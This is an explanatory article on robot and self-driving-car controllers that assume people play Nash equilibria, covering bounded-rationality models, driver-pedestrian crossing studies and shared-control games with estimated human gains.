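# Robot controllers that assume people play a Nash equilibrium, and how safe they are with real people

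## What it means to model a person as a game player, and how the model can be wrong

Game-theoretic control is a way of designing robots, self-driving cars and other automatic machines that act alongside someone else. The designer assigns each party a number to maximize, works out what each would do if both acted intelligently, and programs the machine to play its part in the result. When the other party is a person, the method needs a human model, which is a rule for predicting what the person will do. A common model treats the person as a player who picks the best available action given what the robot does.

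Designers may also want a safety guarantee, which is a proof that no collision or other forbidden state occurs as long as stated assumptions hold. The human model is often one of those assumptions. Real people reason only a few steps ahead, choose inconsistently, misread the robot, and have goals that its designers guessed wrong. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on which of these has happened, because each affects a different part of the mathematics.

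### Two players, one system

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) summarises several years' work on robots that plan around people and gives a general set-up. The state, $x$, describes everything relevant about the world, the robot and the person. For two cars, this is mostly their positions and speeds. At every time step the robot takes an action $u_R$ and the person takes an action $u_H$, which together change the state. Each side receives a reward at every step, $r_R(x,u_R,u_H)$ for the robot and $r_H(x,u_R,u_H)$ for the person, and acts to maximise its total over the interaction, $R_R$ or $R_H$. (Many control engineers minimise costs instead, which changes only the sign.) The problem is a game because both rewards depend on both actions. Each reward also has parameters, such as how much comfort a driver will give up for speed, and neither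 side necessarily knows the other's.

Take some robot plan, a whole sequence of actions $\mathbf{u}_R$. The person's best response is the plan that earns the person the most against it:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H)$$

where $x^0$ is the starting state. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans that are best responses to each other, so that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Players may also choose policies, which give an action for every state that might come up, and the definition carries over unchanged. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, use it in that form for any number of players.

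A Stackelberg game drops the symmetry. A leader commits first and a follower best-responds, so the leader can choose with the reply in mind. A robot that leads works out the person's reply, $\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)$, to each plan it could follow, and commits to the plan that earns it the highest total reward $R_R$ given that reply.

At a Nash equilibrium, the robot takes the person's plan as fixed. As a Stackelberg leader, it expects its own actions to change that plan. If the model predicts that the driver behind will brake when the car edges into a gap, the merge becomes worth trying. Dragan describes this scheme for an automated car but doesn't call it Stackelberg. The car computes its best sequence of actions, takes only the first, observes what has changed and computes again.

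Dragan gives three reasons for not having the modelled person solve the full game. The computation is intractable. When the two rewards differ, there will be many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. Even without these two problems, people do not make everyday decisions that way. A single best response is much easier to compute, but it makes an assumption that is easy to miss in the notation. The person's plan is a function of $\mathbf{u}_R$, so the modelled person has access to the robot's entire plan, including the parts that have not happened yet.

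### Why engineers took up games

The alternative is to forecast each person's path as though the robot were not there, and then steer around the forecasts. Trautman's 2013 Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes how this can fail among pedestrians. The uncertainty in each forecast grows with time, and in a dense crowd the regions where people might be soon cover every way forward. The planner then finds no path that passes its safety test, so it stops the robot or sends it on a needless and sometimes dangerous detour. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

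Trautman shows that even a robot that knew each pedestrian's path perfectly would freeze in some configurations. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot must go all the way round them, even though they would have made room if it had approached. In 488 test runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that forecast the robot and the people jointly, each making room for the other. One robot hit a wall while trying to make way. The joint planner did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely, at densities approaching one person per square metre.

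Trautman's joint forecast was a statistical model with no equilibrium, so the trial supports coupling prediction with planning but provides little evidence about whether people play games well. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021), a later paper on crowd navigation, also argues for this coupling and adds that a robot without it can err in the other direction and become overaggressive. Game theory gave engineers a ready-made way to couple the two. It requires only a reward for each side and the assumption that each side pursues it, not a large record of how people and robots have behaved around each other.

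### Equilibrium as a shield, and where the shield ends

Equilibrium play has a reputation for safety, and in one class of games it deserves it. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent's best response is by definition whatever hurts the robot most. If the robot plays its equilibrium strategy $\sigma_R^*$ and the opponent departs from $\sigma_H^*$ to any other strategy $\sigma_H$, then

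$$R_R(\sigma_R^*,\sigma_H)\ \ge\ R_R(\sigma_R^*,\sigma_H^*)$$

The controller doesn't need to assume that the opponent is clever, because it already plans for the worst the opponent can do, and any mistake can only help the robot.

People do make such mistakes. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), which compares people with language models, examines a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs add up to the same total every round, so it works like a zero-sum game. For 36 of 90 human players, the next move depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied. An opponent who plays the equilibrium mix (half paper, a quarter each rock and scissors) doesn't exploit this habit, but does no worse because of it.

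Driving and shared work are general-sum games, in which the aims partly agree: neither driver wants the crash. The equilibrium condition on the person then reads only

$$R_H(\sigma_R^*,\sigma_H)\ \le\ R_H(\sigma_R^*,\sigma_H^*)$$

This condition limits what the person can gain by deviating. It does not include the robot's reward, so a deviation may lower that reward by any amount. Ganzfried (2022) states in *Safe Equilibrium* that a player who follows a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game can end up with an arbitrarily low payoff. He illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each cell gives the robot's payoff first.

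| | Person swerves | Person goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Robot swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Robot goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and in the third each swerves with probability 0.9. If the robot and the person both play the third, each has an expected payoff of −0.1. If the robot plays the third but the person always goes straight, the robot's expected payoff drops to −1.9, while the person's stays at −0.1, so the person loses nothing by deviating. The two collide if the robot follows the equilibrium in which it goes straight and the person follows the one in which the person goes straight, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

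In a November 2026 paper, Velasevic and colleagues show the same weakness in a simple control problem. Two players push a number towards zero, and it grows by 5 percent a step if neither acts. Each tries to limit both its own effort and the number's final distance from zero. When both follow their equilibrium policies, their combined correction is about 7 percent a step, so the number shrinks by about 2 percent a step. If one player eases off and the combined correction falls to 4 percent, the number grows. Velasevic and colleagues call Nash policies "brittle" for this reason.

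A designer can plan for the worst case instead of predicting what the person will do. The strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, called maximin, coincides with equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games. In Chicken, it means always swerving. A robot that always swerves never crashes, but it has the freezing robot problem because it can't cross a bridge that anyone else wants to cross.

### Models of a less than perfect player

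In 1955, Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing the "global rationality" of economic theory with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have. He wrote that human reasoning can "at best be an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to what game-theoretical models imply. He suggested that people instead search for an option that is good enough. For example, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that meets it. A chess player looks for a move that leads to clearly won positions, which Simon estimated cuts the variations in a sixteen-move sequence from about $10^{24}$ to fewer than 100. He offered these procedures as plausible based on common experience, not experiments. The term "bounded rationality", meaning decision-making limited by time, information and mental effort, appeared two years later.

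Roboticists mostly use a simpler departure from perfection. A noisily rational human picks better actions more often, but not always:

$$P(u_H)\ \propto\ \exp(\beta\, R_H(u_H))$$

The rationality parameter, beta, sets how sharply the person favours better actions. At zero the person chooses at random, and at infinity they always choose the best action. With two options, the chance of choosing the first is $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, where $d$ is how much better the first is than the second. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or sounds was more intense. The answers followed the actual difference, with some randomness when it was small. A driver at a junction seldom makes this kind of comparison, so the model may describe drivers less well.

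Economists include the noise in the equilibrium itself. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the quantal response equilibrium, in which all players choose by expected payoff with some random error and assume that the others do the same. As the error goes to zero, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium. The centipede game, in which two players pass a growing sum back and forth until one takes it, shows why such a model is needed. In theory, the first player takes the sum at once, but according to Goeree and colleagues, fewer than 10 percent do.

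Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour and so predicts nothing. Goeree and colleagues reply that this holds only if the modeller lets the random errors follow different distributions for different options. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, as is usual, the model predicts that people choose the worse of two options at most half the time. The theory therefore does make predictions, but this limit on the behaviour it can describe matters for safety.

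Level-k models describe people by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player ignores the other player, and a level-k player best-responds to a level-(k−1) player. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people each name a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the average. When the fraction is two thirds, someone who expects random guesses averaging 50 says 33, someone who expects others to say 33 says 22, and so on down to the only Nash equilibrium, where everybody says 0. With fractions of one half and two thirds, nobody said 0 in the first round. Almost half of the guesses were near the first or second step, and only 6 to 10 percent were at the third or beyond. In the one-half sessions the best guess was about 13.5, so a player who said 0 because it was the equilibrium would have done badly. Guesses fell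 over the four rounds, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps. The first-round results are the relevant ones for a robot that meets a driver only once, at one junction.

In *On Players Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) sorted players of three-by-three games into five boundedly rational types by how each type models the other players. They also tested for a type with rational expectations and rejected it. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that people's first responses to a game often deviate systematically from equilibrium, and that level-k models often predict these responses better. In control engineering, *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) builds a small set of level-k policies and uses the Nash equilibrium as the infinite-level reference.

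### Three errors to keep apart

Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, point out that Nash equilibrium requires players to best-respond to their beliefs about the other player and requires those beliefs to be correct. A robot controller also requires its designer to specify the person's reward correctly, and any one of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold.

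A person may choose noisily or reason only to a limited depth, and so miss the best action even when they know the facts. A person may also be wrong about what the robot will do next or what it is trying to achieve, and choose an action that would be right if those beliefs were true. Or the robot may be wrong about what the person wants. In that case the person chooses well, with correct beliefs, but pursues something that the designer left out of the model or weighted badly. Ganzfried remarks that an opponent who looks irrational may simply have a different model of the game. All three cases look the same to the controller, because in each the person took an action that the model gave a low probability.

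These categories overlap somewhat. A level-k player best-responds exactly, but to an oversimplified model of the other player, so limited reasoning leads to a mistaken belief. People also misjudge risks in systematic ways, which prospect theory describes. These errors belong with the failures of choice, although they are not random. The ASU RISE Lab, a robotics group, notes in its guide to human models that noisy rationality cannot describe such systematic bias.

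Noise in people's choices and errors in their beliefs show up separately in the laboratory. Friedman and Ward had subjects play six versions of a two-player game with opposed interests, changing one player's prize between versions, and asked them what they expected their opponents to do. The players whose prize changed split their choices fairly evenly in every version, but their opponents expected them to go overwhelmingly for the prize when it was large and avoid it when it was small. When Friedman and Ward removed either the noise in choices or the errors in beliefs from their calculations, the predictions moved well away from what people had done. Quantal response equilibrium drops Nash's assumption that people always choose their best action, but it still assumes that they correctly predict how often others will choose each action, mistakes included.

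### A crossing, worked through

Suppose a robot car and a person's car approach a narrow crossing, and the robot is going to drive on. The person can yield, with a penalty of 1 for lost time, or drive on too and crash, with a penalty of 10. If the robot waited instead, the person could drive on with no penalty.

A noisily rational person who knows that the robot will not stop still drives on with probability $1/(1+e^{9\beta})$, because driving on is worse by 9. That probability is about 0.012 percent, or one time in 8,100, at beta 1, 1.1 percent at beta 0.5, and 14 percent at beta 0.2. These probabilities can determine which actions a safety analysis includes. Some monitors compute an unsafe set, the states from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding a collision given the actions the analysis allows the person. If a designer left out every action below 1 percent, the analysis at beta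 1 would omit driving on, the action that causes the crash.

A perfectly rational person with sound aims will drive on if they are confident enough that the robot will wait. If they give probability $q$ to its waiting, driving on has an expected cost of $10(1-q)$, against 1 for yielding, so they drive on every time when $q$ is above 0.9. A person could easily become this confident after a week of watching other robot cars stop. They could also get there by thinking one step further. If they take the robot for a level-1 player, which expects random behaviour from others and therefore yields, they will conclude that the road is free.

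No value of beta reproduces this person's behavior. As beta falls, the predicted chance of driving on rises towards 50 percent but never exceeds it, because someone with correct beliefs who chooses noisily is never more likely to pick the worse option than the better one. With beta at 1 and a 95 percent belief that the robot will wait, the chance is 62 percent. The gap between model and person grows over time. If the controller treats ten successive decisions as independent draws at beta 0.2, the predicted chance that the person keeps driving through all ten is about three in a billion, whereas a person with a mistaken belief keeps driving until something corrects that belief.

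The error can also be in the robot's model of the person. Suppose the person's cost of yielding is really 9.5, perhaps because the road is icy and hard braking would put the car in the ditch, and this is the only number the robot has wrong. The person knows exactly what the robot will do and has a beta of 1. Driving on is now worse than yielding by only 0.5, so the probability that the person drives on is 38 percent, about three thousand times what the robot computed.

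If people drive on more often than the model predicts, a designer may lower beta until it fits. The added noise makes the robot more cautious, but it does not represent a mistaken belief, and it makes the robot cautious in the wrong situations. At beta 0.2, the model also predicts that people choose almost at random when little is at stake. If the penalty is 1 for yielding and 2 for a bump, it predicts that people drive on 45 percent of the time, so the robot hesitates in encounters that people handle without trouble. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to wait needs better information about the robot. Dragan reports that when a robot arm exaggerated the sideways sweep of its reach, onlookers worked out sooner which of two objects it was reaching for.

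## Drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators: do people play the equilibrium?

Unlike people in laboratory games, drivers and pedestrians have no payoff table and only a few seconds to decide. But they have years of practice, so they might follow the equilibrium either less or more closely than Nagel's subjects did. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested this at the University of Leeds by putting a driver and a pedestrian in the same virtual street. They concluded that road users do not play the Nash equilibrium, but their data support only the narrower claim that people did not play one particular equilibrium of the game. The model that outperformed it is itself a noisy equilibrium.

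### Forty meetings per pair

Thirty-two pairs took part, each with one driver and one pedestrian. The driver sat in a real Jaguar inside a projection dome on a moving platform. The pedestrian walked around a nine-by-four-metre room with the street projected on its walls and floor, and appeared to the driver as a figure made of pink spheres. In each trial the pedestrian stood behind a bus stop until a tone sounded, when the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds from the crossing. The pedestrian then stepped to the kerb, where the two could see each other. Half the trials had a zebra crossing, where British rules give the pedestrian priority, and half had an unmarked road. Each pair did 40 trials, four for each combination of timing and road type. The researchers told both people to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe.

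The step to the kerb took about a second, which left the pedestrian a gap of 2 to 6 seconds. The gaps below exclude that second. At the zebra crossing, every pedestrian went first whenever the gap was 4 seconds or more. On the unmarked road, only three pedestrians ever went first at 2 seconds, and even at 6 seconds the pedestrian went first only a little over 80 percent of the time.

*Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models* (Kalantari, 2023), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the full statistics. Each extra second of gap multiplied the odds that the pedestrian went first by about six. Removing the zebra crossing divided those odds by about 160, so having a crossing raised them as much as roughly 2.7 extra seconds of gap.

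Pairs differed a lot in who went first. Nine of the 32 pedestrians went first in every zebra trial, and three never went first on the unmarked road. Differences between pairs made up 43 percent of the variation that the measured factors left unexplained. Personality questionnaires did little to explain these differences. Altruism scores had no detectable effect on who went first, and pedestrians who scored higher than their driver on sensation-seeking went first slightly less often, the opposite of what one might expect.

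### From payoffs to a crossing probability

To turn this into a game, Kalantari and colleagues used a payoff table that Wu and colleagues published in 2019. Let $g$ be the gap in seconds, $s$ the time the pedestrian needs to cross, and $k=1/g$ the perceived risk, which is larger when the car is closer. The weight $a$ sets how much time matters compared with risk, and $c$, which is at least 1, adds to the delay if both go and have to stop short. The driver's payoff is listed first.

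| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | $-k-acg,\ -k-acs$ | $k+ag,\ k-as$ |
| Driver waits | $k-ag,\ k+as$ | $k-ag,\ k-as$ |

This is a version of Chicken, with the same pattern of three equilibria as at the single-lane bridge. Kalantari and colleagues tested the mixed one, in which both sides choose at random. In a mixed equilibrium each side's probabilities must leave the other side indifferent, because a player who strictly preferred one action would stop randomising. Suppose the pedestrian goes with probability $p$. A driver who waits gets $k-ag$ whatever happens. A driver who goes gets $p(-k-acg)+(1-p)(k+ag)$. Setting the two equal gives

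$$p=\frac{2ag}{2k+(1+c)ag}$$

With $a=0.5$ and $c=1.5$, the model predicts that the pedestrian goes first 57 percent of the time at a 2-second gap and 77 percent at 6 seconds. The probability rises with the gap, as it should. But the table doesn't depend on whether there is a zebra crossing, so the model predicts the same behaviour with and without one, whereas in the simulators the crossing changed the odds by a factor of 160.

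Kalantari and colleagues therefore wrote a second table. In it, people who go without having priority feel more at risk, people who wait lose the time it takes the other to arrive and cross, and both lose time if both wait. Here is that table for an unmarked road, with a gap and a crossing time of 3 seconds each and the other parameters set at values inside the ranges that the researchers allowed:

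| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | −2.49, −2.56 | +1.53, −2.40 |
| Driver waits | −2.40, +0.80 | −1.44, −1.44 |

In the mixed equilibrium of this game, the pedestrian goes 97 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent at a zebra crossing with the same numbers but the priority reversed. Pedestrians in the model therefore step out more often where the driver has priority. This is because priority makes going more attractive to the driver, so the pedestrian must go more often to keep the driver indifferent. The ordering holds for every parameter setting that produces valid probabilities. In the experiment, however, only seven of the 32 pedestrians ever went first on an unmarked road with a 3-second gap.

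### The dual accumulator

The rival model comes from psychology, where Golman, Bhatia and Kane introduced it in 2020 and found that it predicted choices in economic games better than quantal response equilibrium or level-k reasoning. It describes a person who goes back and forth between two questions: what is the other likely to do, and what should I do in that case? Each side has an accumulator, a running value for each of its actions. For the driver's action $i$,

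$$V_D(i,t)=\gamma\,V_D(i,t-1)+(1-\gamma)\sum_j P_P(j,t-1)\,v_D(i,j)$$

$$P_D(i,t)=\frac{e^{\beta V_D(i,t)}}{\sum_{i'}e^{\beta V_D(i',t)}}$$

where $v_D(i,j)$ is the driver's payoff when the pedestrian does $j$, $P_P(j,t-1)$ is the current guess that the pedestrian will do $j$, and $\gamma$ is how much of the old value survives each round. The pedestrian has the same two equations with the roles exchanged. In the original model each side imagines one action by the other at random in each round. The Leeds version takes the average over both actions, which removes the random sampling.

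In the unmarked-road example, the driver and the pedestrian each start with a 50 percent chance of going. At those odds, going is worth −0.48 to the driver and waiting −1.92. For the pedestrian the values are −0.88 and −1.92. Both therefore lean strongly towards going, and in the next round each expects the other to go. A clash is now worse than waiting for both of them, by 0.09 for the driver and 0.16 for the pedestrian. Because the pedestrian's difference is larger, the pedestrian's probability of going falls further, which makes going attractive to the driver again. The rounds continue until the probabilities change by less than 0.001. With beta at 18 and $\gamma$ at 0.1, settings that the researchers tried, the driver ends up almost certain to go and the pedestrian goes 5 percent of the time. At the zebra crossing the roles swap and the pedestrian is almost certain to go.

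The same payoffs give 97 percent under one solution method and 5 percent under the other. A robot car that used the mixed equilibrium would predict that nearly everyone at the roadside will walk out in front of it.

### Two payoff tables, two solution methods

When a game-theoretic prediction fails, the payoffs may be wrong or people may not be playing the equilibrium. To separate these causes, Kalantari and colleagues solved both payoff tables with both solution methods. They also fitted a logit model, a standard regression that uses the gap, the crossing type and the pedestrian's waiting time but no game theory. The errors below, from Kalantari's thesis, are root mean squared differences between the predicted and observed probability that the pedestrian goes first.

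| Payoffs | Solution method | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mixed equilibrium | 0.262 | 0.339 | 96 |
| Original | Dual accumulator | 0.209 | 0.290 | 99 |
| Revised | Mixed equilibrium | 0.237 | 0.568 | 160 |
| Revised | Dual accumulator | 0.088 | 0.139 | 162 |
| None (logit) | None | 0.150 | 0.195 | 128 |

The paper reports that the best model cut the error by 70 percent at the zebra crossing and 67 percent on the unmarked road. The thesis figures give 66 and 59 percent. Both comparisons are with a model that uses the original payoff table and the mixed equilibrium, and that does not distinguish between the two kinds of crossing. Changing only the solution method cuts the error by 20 and 14 percent. Changing only the payoffs helps a little at the zebra crossing but makes the predictions much worse on the unmarked road, where the error of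 0.568 is larger than any that a constant fifty-fifty prediction could produce. Most of the improvement appears only when both change together, so a better account of how people reason cannot explain all of it.

The logit model beats three of the four game models. The best game model, the dual accumulator, still beats the logit model, but its advantage shrinks to 41 and 29 percent. Two standard scores penalise extra parameters, and lower is better on both. The dual accumulator is clearly ahead on the Akaike criterion, at 706 against 885, but almost level with the logit model on the stricter Bayesian criterion, at 1,541 against 1,544. The researchers estimated the dual accumulator's five payoff parameters separately for each pair, from about 40 trials per pair, and scored the model on those same trials.

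### Which equilibrium failed

Kalantari and colleagues argue that no other payoff table would fix the mixed equilibrium's predictions, because it sets each person's behaviour by the other person's payoffs. The perverse effect of priority supports their argument. The mixed equilibrium is the wrong tool for predicting how often a pedestrian steps out, however carefully a designer measures what pedestrians want.

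The original game has two other equilibria. In one, the driver waits and the pedestrian goes, which describes all the zebra trials of nine pairs. In the other, the pedestrian waits and the driver goes, which describes all the unmarked trials of three pairs. A zebra crossing may work by showing both sides which of the two to play. Neither equilibrium can explain a pair that varies its behaviour under identical conditions, so a fair test would add some noise to each.

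The dual accumulator comes close to being that test. When its values stop changing, each value $V$ equals the action's expected payoff against the other side's current probabilities, and the probabilities follow from the values by the logit rule. Those are the conditions for a quantal response equilibrium. In the worked example, beta is high, and the process ends close to the ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the driver goes and the pedestrian waits. The Leeds modellers in effect compared a mixed equilibrium without errors with an equilibrium with errors, and the back-and-forth of deliberation determined which such equilibrium was reached when there were several.

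The accumulator adds a prediction about time, since some games take more rounds to settle than others. The number of rounds correlated with how long pedestrians took to start crossing, but only at 0.21 over 823 trials, too weak to support much of a claim about how they think. The model also treats each trial as one decision in a new game, whereas these pairs met 40 times and could brake, hesitate or speed up throughout. *Data for "Driver-pedestrian interactions at unsignalized crossings"* is public, so anyone can fit the two simpler equilibria with errors.

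### The same models on real streets

Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, applied the five models to traffic at two marked crossings in Leeds. Sensors on light poles recorded each site for a week, and after checking the video the researchers kept 562 encounters between one car and one pedestrian (or a couple). Pedestrians responded to the gap much as participants had in the simulator, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two settings at crossings of the same type. When the pedestrian went first, drivers lost 2.6 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 in the simulator.

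The differences between the models mostly disappeared, and all except the mixed equilibrium with the revised payoffs fitted well and about equally. The dual accumulator with the revised payoffs still fitted the pooled data best, but the accumulator with the original payoffs fitted best at the ordinary zebra crossing. At the staggered crossing, where people cross one lane at a time, the logit model and the mixed equilibrium with the original payoffs did best once the scores penalised extra parameters.

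Kalantari and colleagues point out that they fitted these models to the average pedestrian, because the sensors could not follow the same person through 40 crossings. Another reason is probably that both sites had a marked crossing, so ignoring the markings put a model at much less of a disadvantage. The first reason matters more for a robot, which meets most pedestrians once and has no personal parameters for them. The street results are therefore a better guide to what it can expect than the simulator results.

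Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Nash equilibrium. They used a drone to film a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, and tracked 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. Every second, they set up a new game between each turning vehicle and the traffic in its way. In each game, drivers first pick a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a path and speed for the next five seconds.

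The Waterloo study compared 25 models from three families. In the simplest family, drivers don't reason about what the others want and either hope for the best outcome or guard against the worst. In the level-k family, about half the drivers are of that kind, and the rest respond to them. In the Nash family, drivers follow a pure equilibrium, meaning one without deliberate randomising, but they make errors, and the worse an error would be for the driver, the rarer it is. The Nash family fitted best. This is consistent with the Leeds data, because Leeds did not directly test a pure equilibrium with errors.

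The Nash model was also the most sensitive to how it was set up. It did best when the modelled drivers considered the extremes of what another car might do as well as its most typical path. When they considered only one path for each manoeuvre, the Nash model predicted new data worse than any of the other 24 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki recommend the non-strategic or level-k models for planners that lack the computing power to consider more than one path.

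The situation mattered more than the choice of model. Drivers in the middle of a right turn stayed close to the predictions, with average rationality parameters between 174 and 861 depending on the model. For drivers preparing to turn left, the range was 13 to 28. A controller that used a single rationality parameter for all drivers would therefore greatly overestimate how closely they follow the predictions just before a left turn, where one car has to cross another's path. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the rewards by hand, with half the weight on respecting pedestrians' right of way, and they note that a choice counts as an error only relative to the rewards assumed. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) drops the assumption that everyone reasons alike. Its model can include drivers who don't reason about others, drivers who do, and drivers who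 also allow for others following different models.

### A better fit can hide the close calls

Simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars raises the same question, because the simulated drivers need a rule for how to behave. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, trained them to play a quantal response equilibrium and compared the result with recorded traffic from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets. Real drivers' actions were less surprising under this model, at 2.83 bits per action, than under an equilibrium model with perfectly rational drivers, at 3.44.

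That rational model used coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the players and nobody gains by deciding in advance to ignore it, so the result is not a direct test against Nash. The lead over other kinds of model was much smaller. A level-k model scored 2.94, and a generative model that did not use an equilibrium scored 2.87. The simulated drivers collided in 1.2 percent of runs with quantal response and 1.1 percent with the rational model.

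Pham and colleagues also varied beta. Between 2 and 15, the fit changed by at most 0.15 bits, about as much as it moved when they changed a smoothing setting in the measurement. The share of scenarios with a close call, meaning less than three seconds to a collision, fell from 34 percent to 8. Two models of the driver can therefore look almost equally realistic on average and differ fourfold in how often they produce the situations that a safety test is about. When the researchers estimated beta from the recordings, they got about 9 for motorway merging and 5 for left turns across traffic, so left turns came out as the noisier manoeuvre here as well. (The numbers are not comparable with Waterloo's, because beta depends on the scale of the rewards.)

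### When the vehicle has no driver

Both players in Leeds were human, and each had long experience of people in the other role. The dual accumulator model accordingly assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs and uses them to work out the other's likely choice. A pedestrian may not know a robot car's payoffs, so the general findings, such as the effects of gap and markings and the large differences between people, should apply to robot cars better than the fitted numbers do.

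*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) put 27 pedestrians in that position for 20 crossings each. The researchers fitted the Sequential Chicken model described in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020). In the model, the two sides approach each other and repeatedly choose whether to slow down or continue, and a solver picks one equilibrium. One number, how bad a collision is compared with losing time, has to be estimated from behaviour.

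Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contests and the vehicle 43 percent. The vehicle hit nobody, but the study needed three emergency stops. The model fit the data best when a crash counted the same as a three-second wait.

It is hard to believe that anyone has that preference. More likely, the pedestrians expected the vehicle to stop in time, or the experimenters to stop it, and the model could represent that belief only through the penalty it assigned to a crash. A controller that treated the three seconds as a real preference would misjudge what pedestrians want, and its predictions would fail as soon as people stopped believing that the vehicle would brake for them.

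## A person and a robot steadying the same system

In shared control, a person and a robot act on the same machine or object at the same time, as when a patient and a rehabilitation robot hold one handle, or a driver and a steering assistant turn one wheel. Both keep correcting as the object moves, whereas a driver and a pedestrian interact for only a few seconds. If the robot has the wrong model of its partner, it corrects too much or too little at every step, and the errors can build up until the object no longer settles.

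### Linear dynamics, quadratic costs

Control engineers often write shared control as a linear-quadratic game. They measure the state $x$ from the target, so that $x=0$ means the task is done, and assume that it changes linearly:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+B_Hu_{H,t}+B_Ru_{R,t}$$

The matrix $A$ describes what the object does when nobody touches it, and $B_H$ and $B_R$ describe how each player's action moves it. Each player $i$ has a quadratic cost over $T$ steps:

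$$J_i=x_T^\top Q_{T,i}\,x_T+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(x_t^\top Q_i\,x_t+u_{i,t}^\top R_i\,u_{i,t}\right)$$

The $Q$ matrices set how heavily the player is penalized for error, and $R_i$ sets how heavily the player is penalized for effort. Error and effort are both squared, so doubling an error quadruples its penalty.

Suppose the person always makes a correction proportional to the error, $u_H=K_Hx$. The matrix $K_H$ is called the person's gain, and in this model it describes their behaviour completely. The robot then has a one-player problem, with $A+B_HK_H$ in place of $A$, and its best response is a gain too:

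$$K_R=-(R_R+B_R^\top P_RB_R)^{-1}B_R^\top P_R\,(A+B_HK_H)$$

Here $x^\top P_Rx$ is the cost that the robot still has to pay from state $x$ onwards. The designer computes $P_R$ backwards from the final step with a Riccati equation, in which $F=A+B_HK_H+B_RK_R$ is the system with both players acting:

$$P_R\ \leftarrow\ Q_R+K_R^\top R_RK_R+F^\top P_RF$$

The person has the same pair of equations with the subscripts swapped. The two Riccati equations are coupled, because each player's gain appears in the other player's equation, and solving them together gives the Nash equilibrium. They can be solved in advance, so during the task the robot only multiplies the measured state by a matrix.

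The matrix $F$ also determines whether the object settles. If all its eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1, any error dies out, and if one has magnitude greater than 1, some errors grow. Since $F$ contains $K_H$, a proof that the equilibrium is stable applies to a real person only if their gain is close enough to the model's.

### A robot that estimates its partner's gain

The robot can try to measure $K_H$ instead of assuming it. Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) built such a controller in *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*. The person holds a handle on the end of the robot and moves it to a target. Drnach and Ting (2019) explain in a commentary, *Ask this robot for a helping hand*, that the robot compares the predicted motion with the actual motion and uses the difference to estimate how the person turns errors into forces. It then recomputes its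 own response.

Musić and Hirche, in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, extended the estimator from reaching a fixed target to following a moving one. The robot runs a simulation of the handle alongside the real one, with its current estimate $\hat K_H$ standing in for the person. If $\hat x$ is the simulated state and both players act through the same matrix $B$, the estimate changes roughly as

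$$\frac{d\hat K_H}{dt}\ \propto\ B^\top(x-\hat x)\,x^\top$$

If the real handle approaches the target faster than the simulated one, the person must be correcting more strongly than the robot estimated, so the estimated gain grows in size. Musić and Hirche prove that the prediction error goes to zero. The estimated gain is guaranteed to reach the true one only if the movement varies enough, because a hand resting on the target gives no information about how hard the person would pull if the handle slipped. In their simulation, the target followed a sum of sine waves with twice as many frequencies as there were unknown parameters. With a real person and a noisy device, Musić and Hirche cut the estimator's learning rate from 10,000 to 10.

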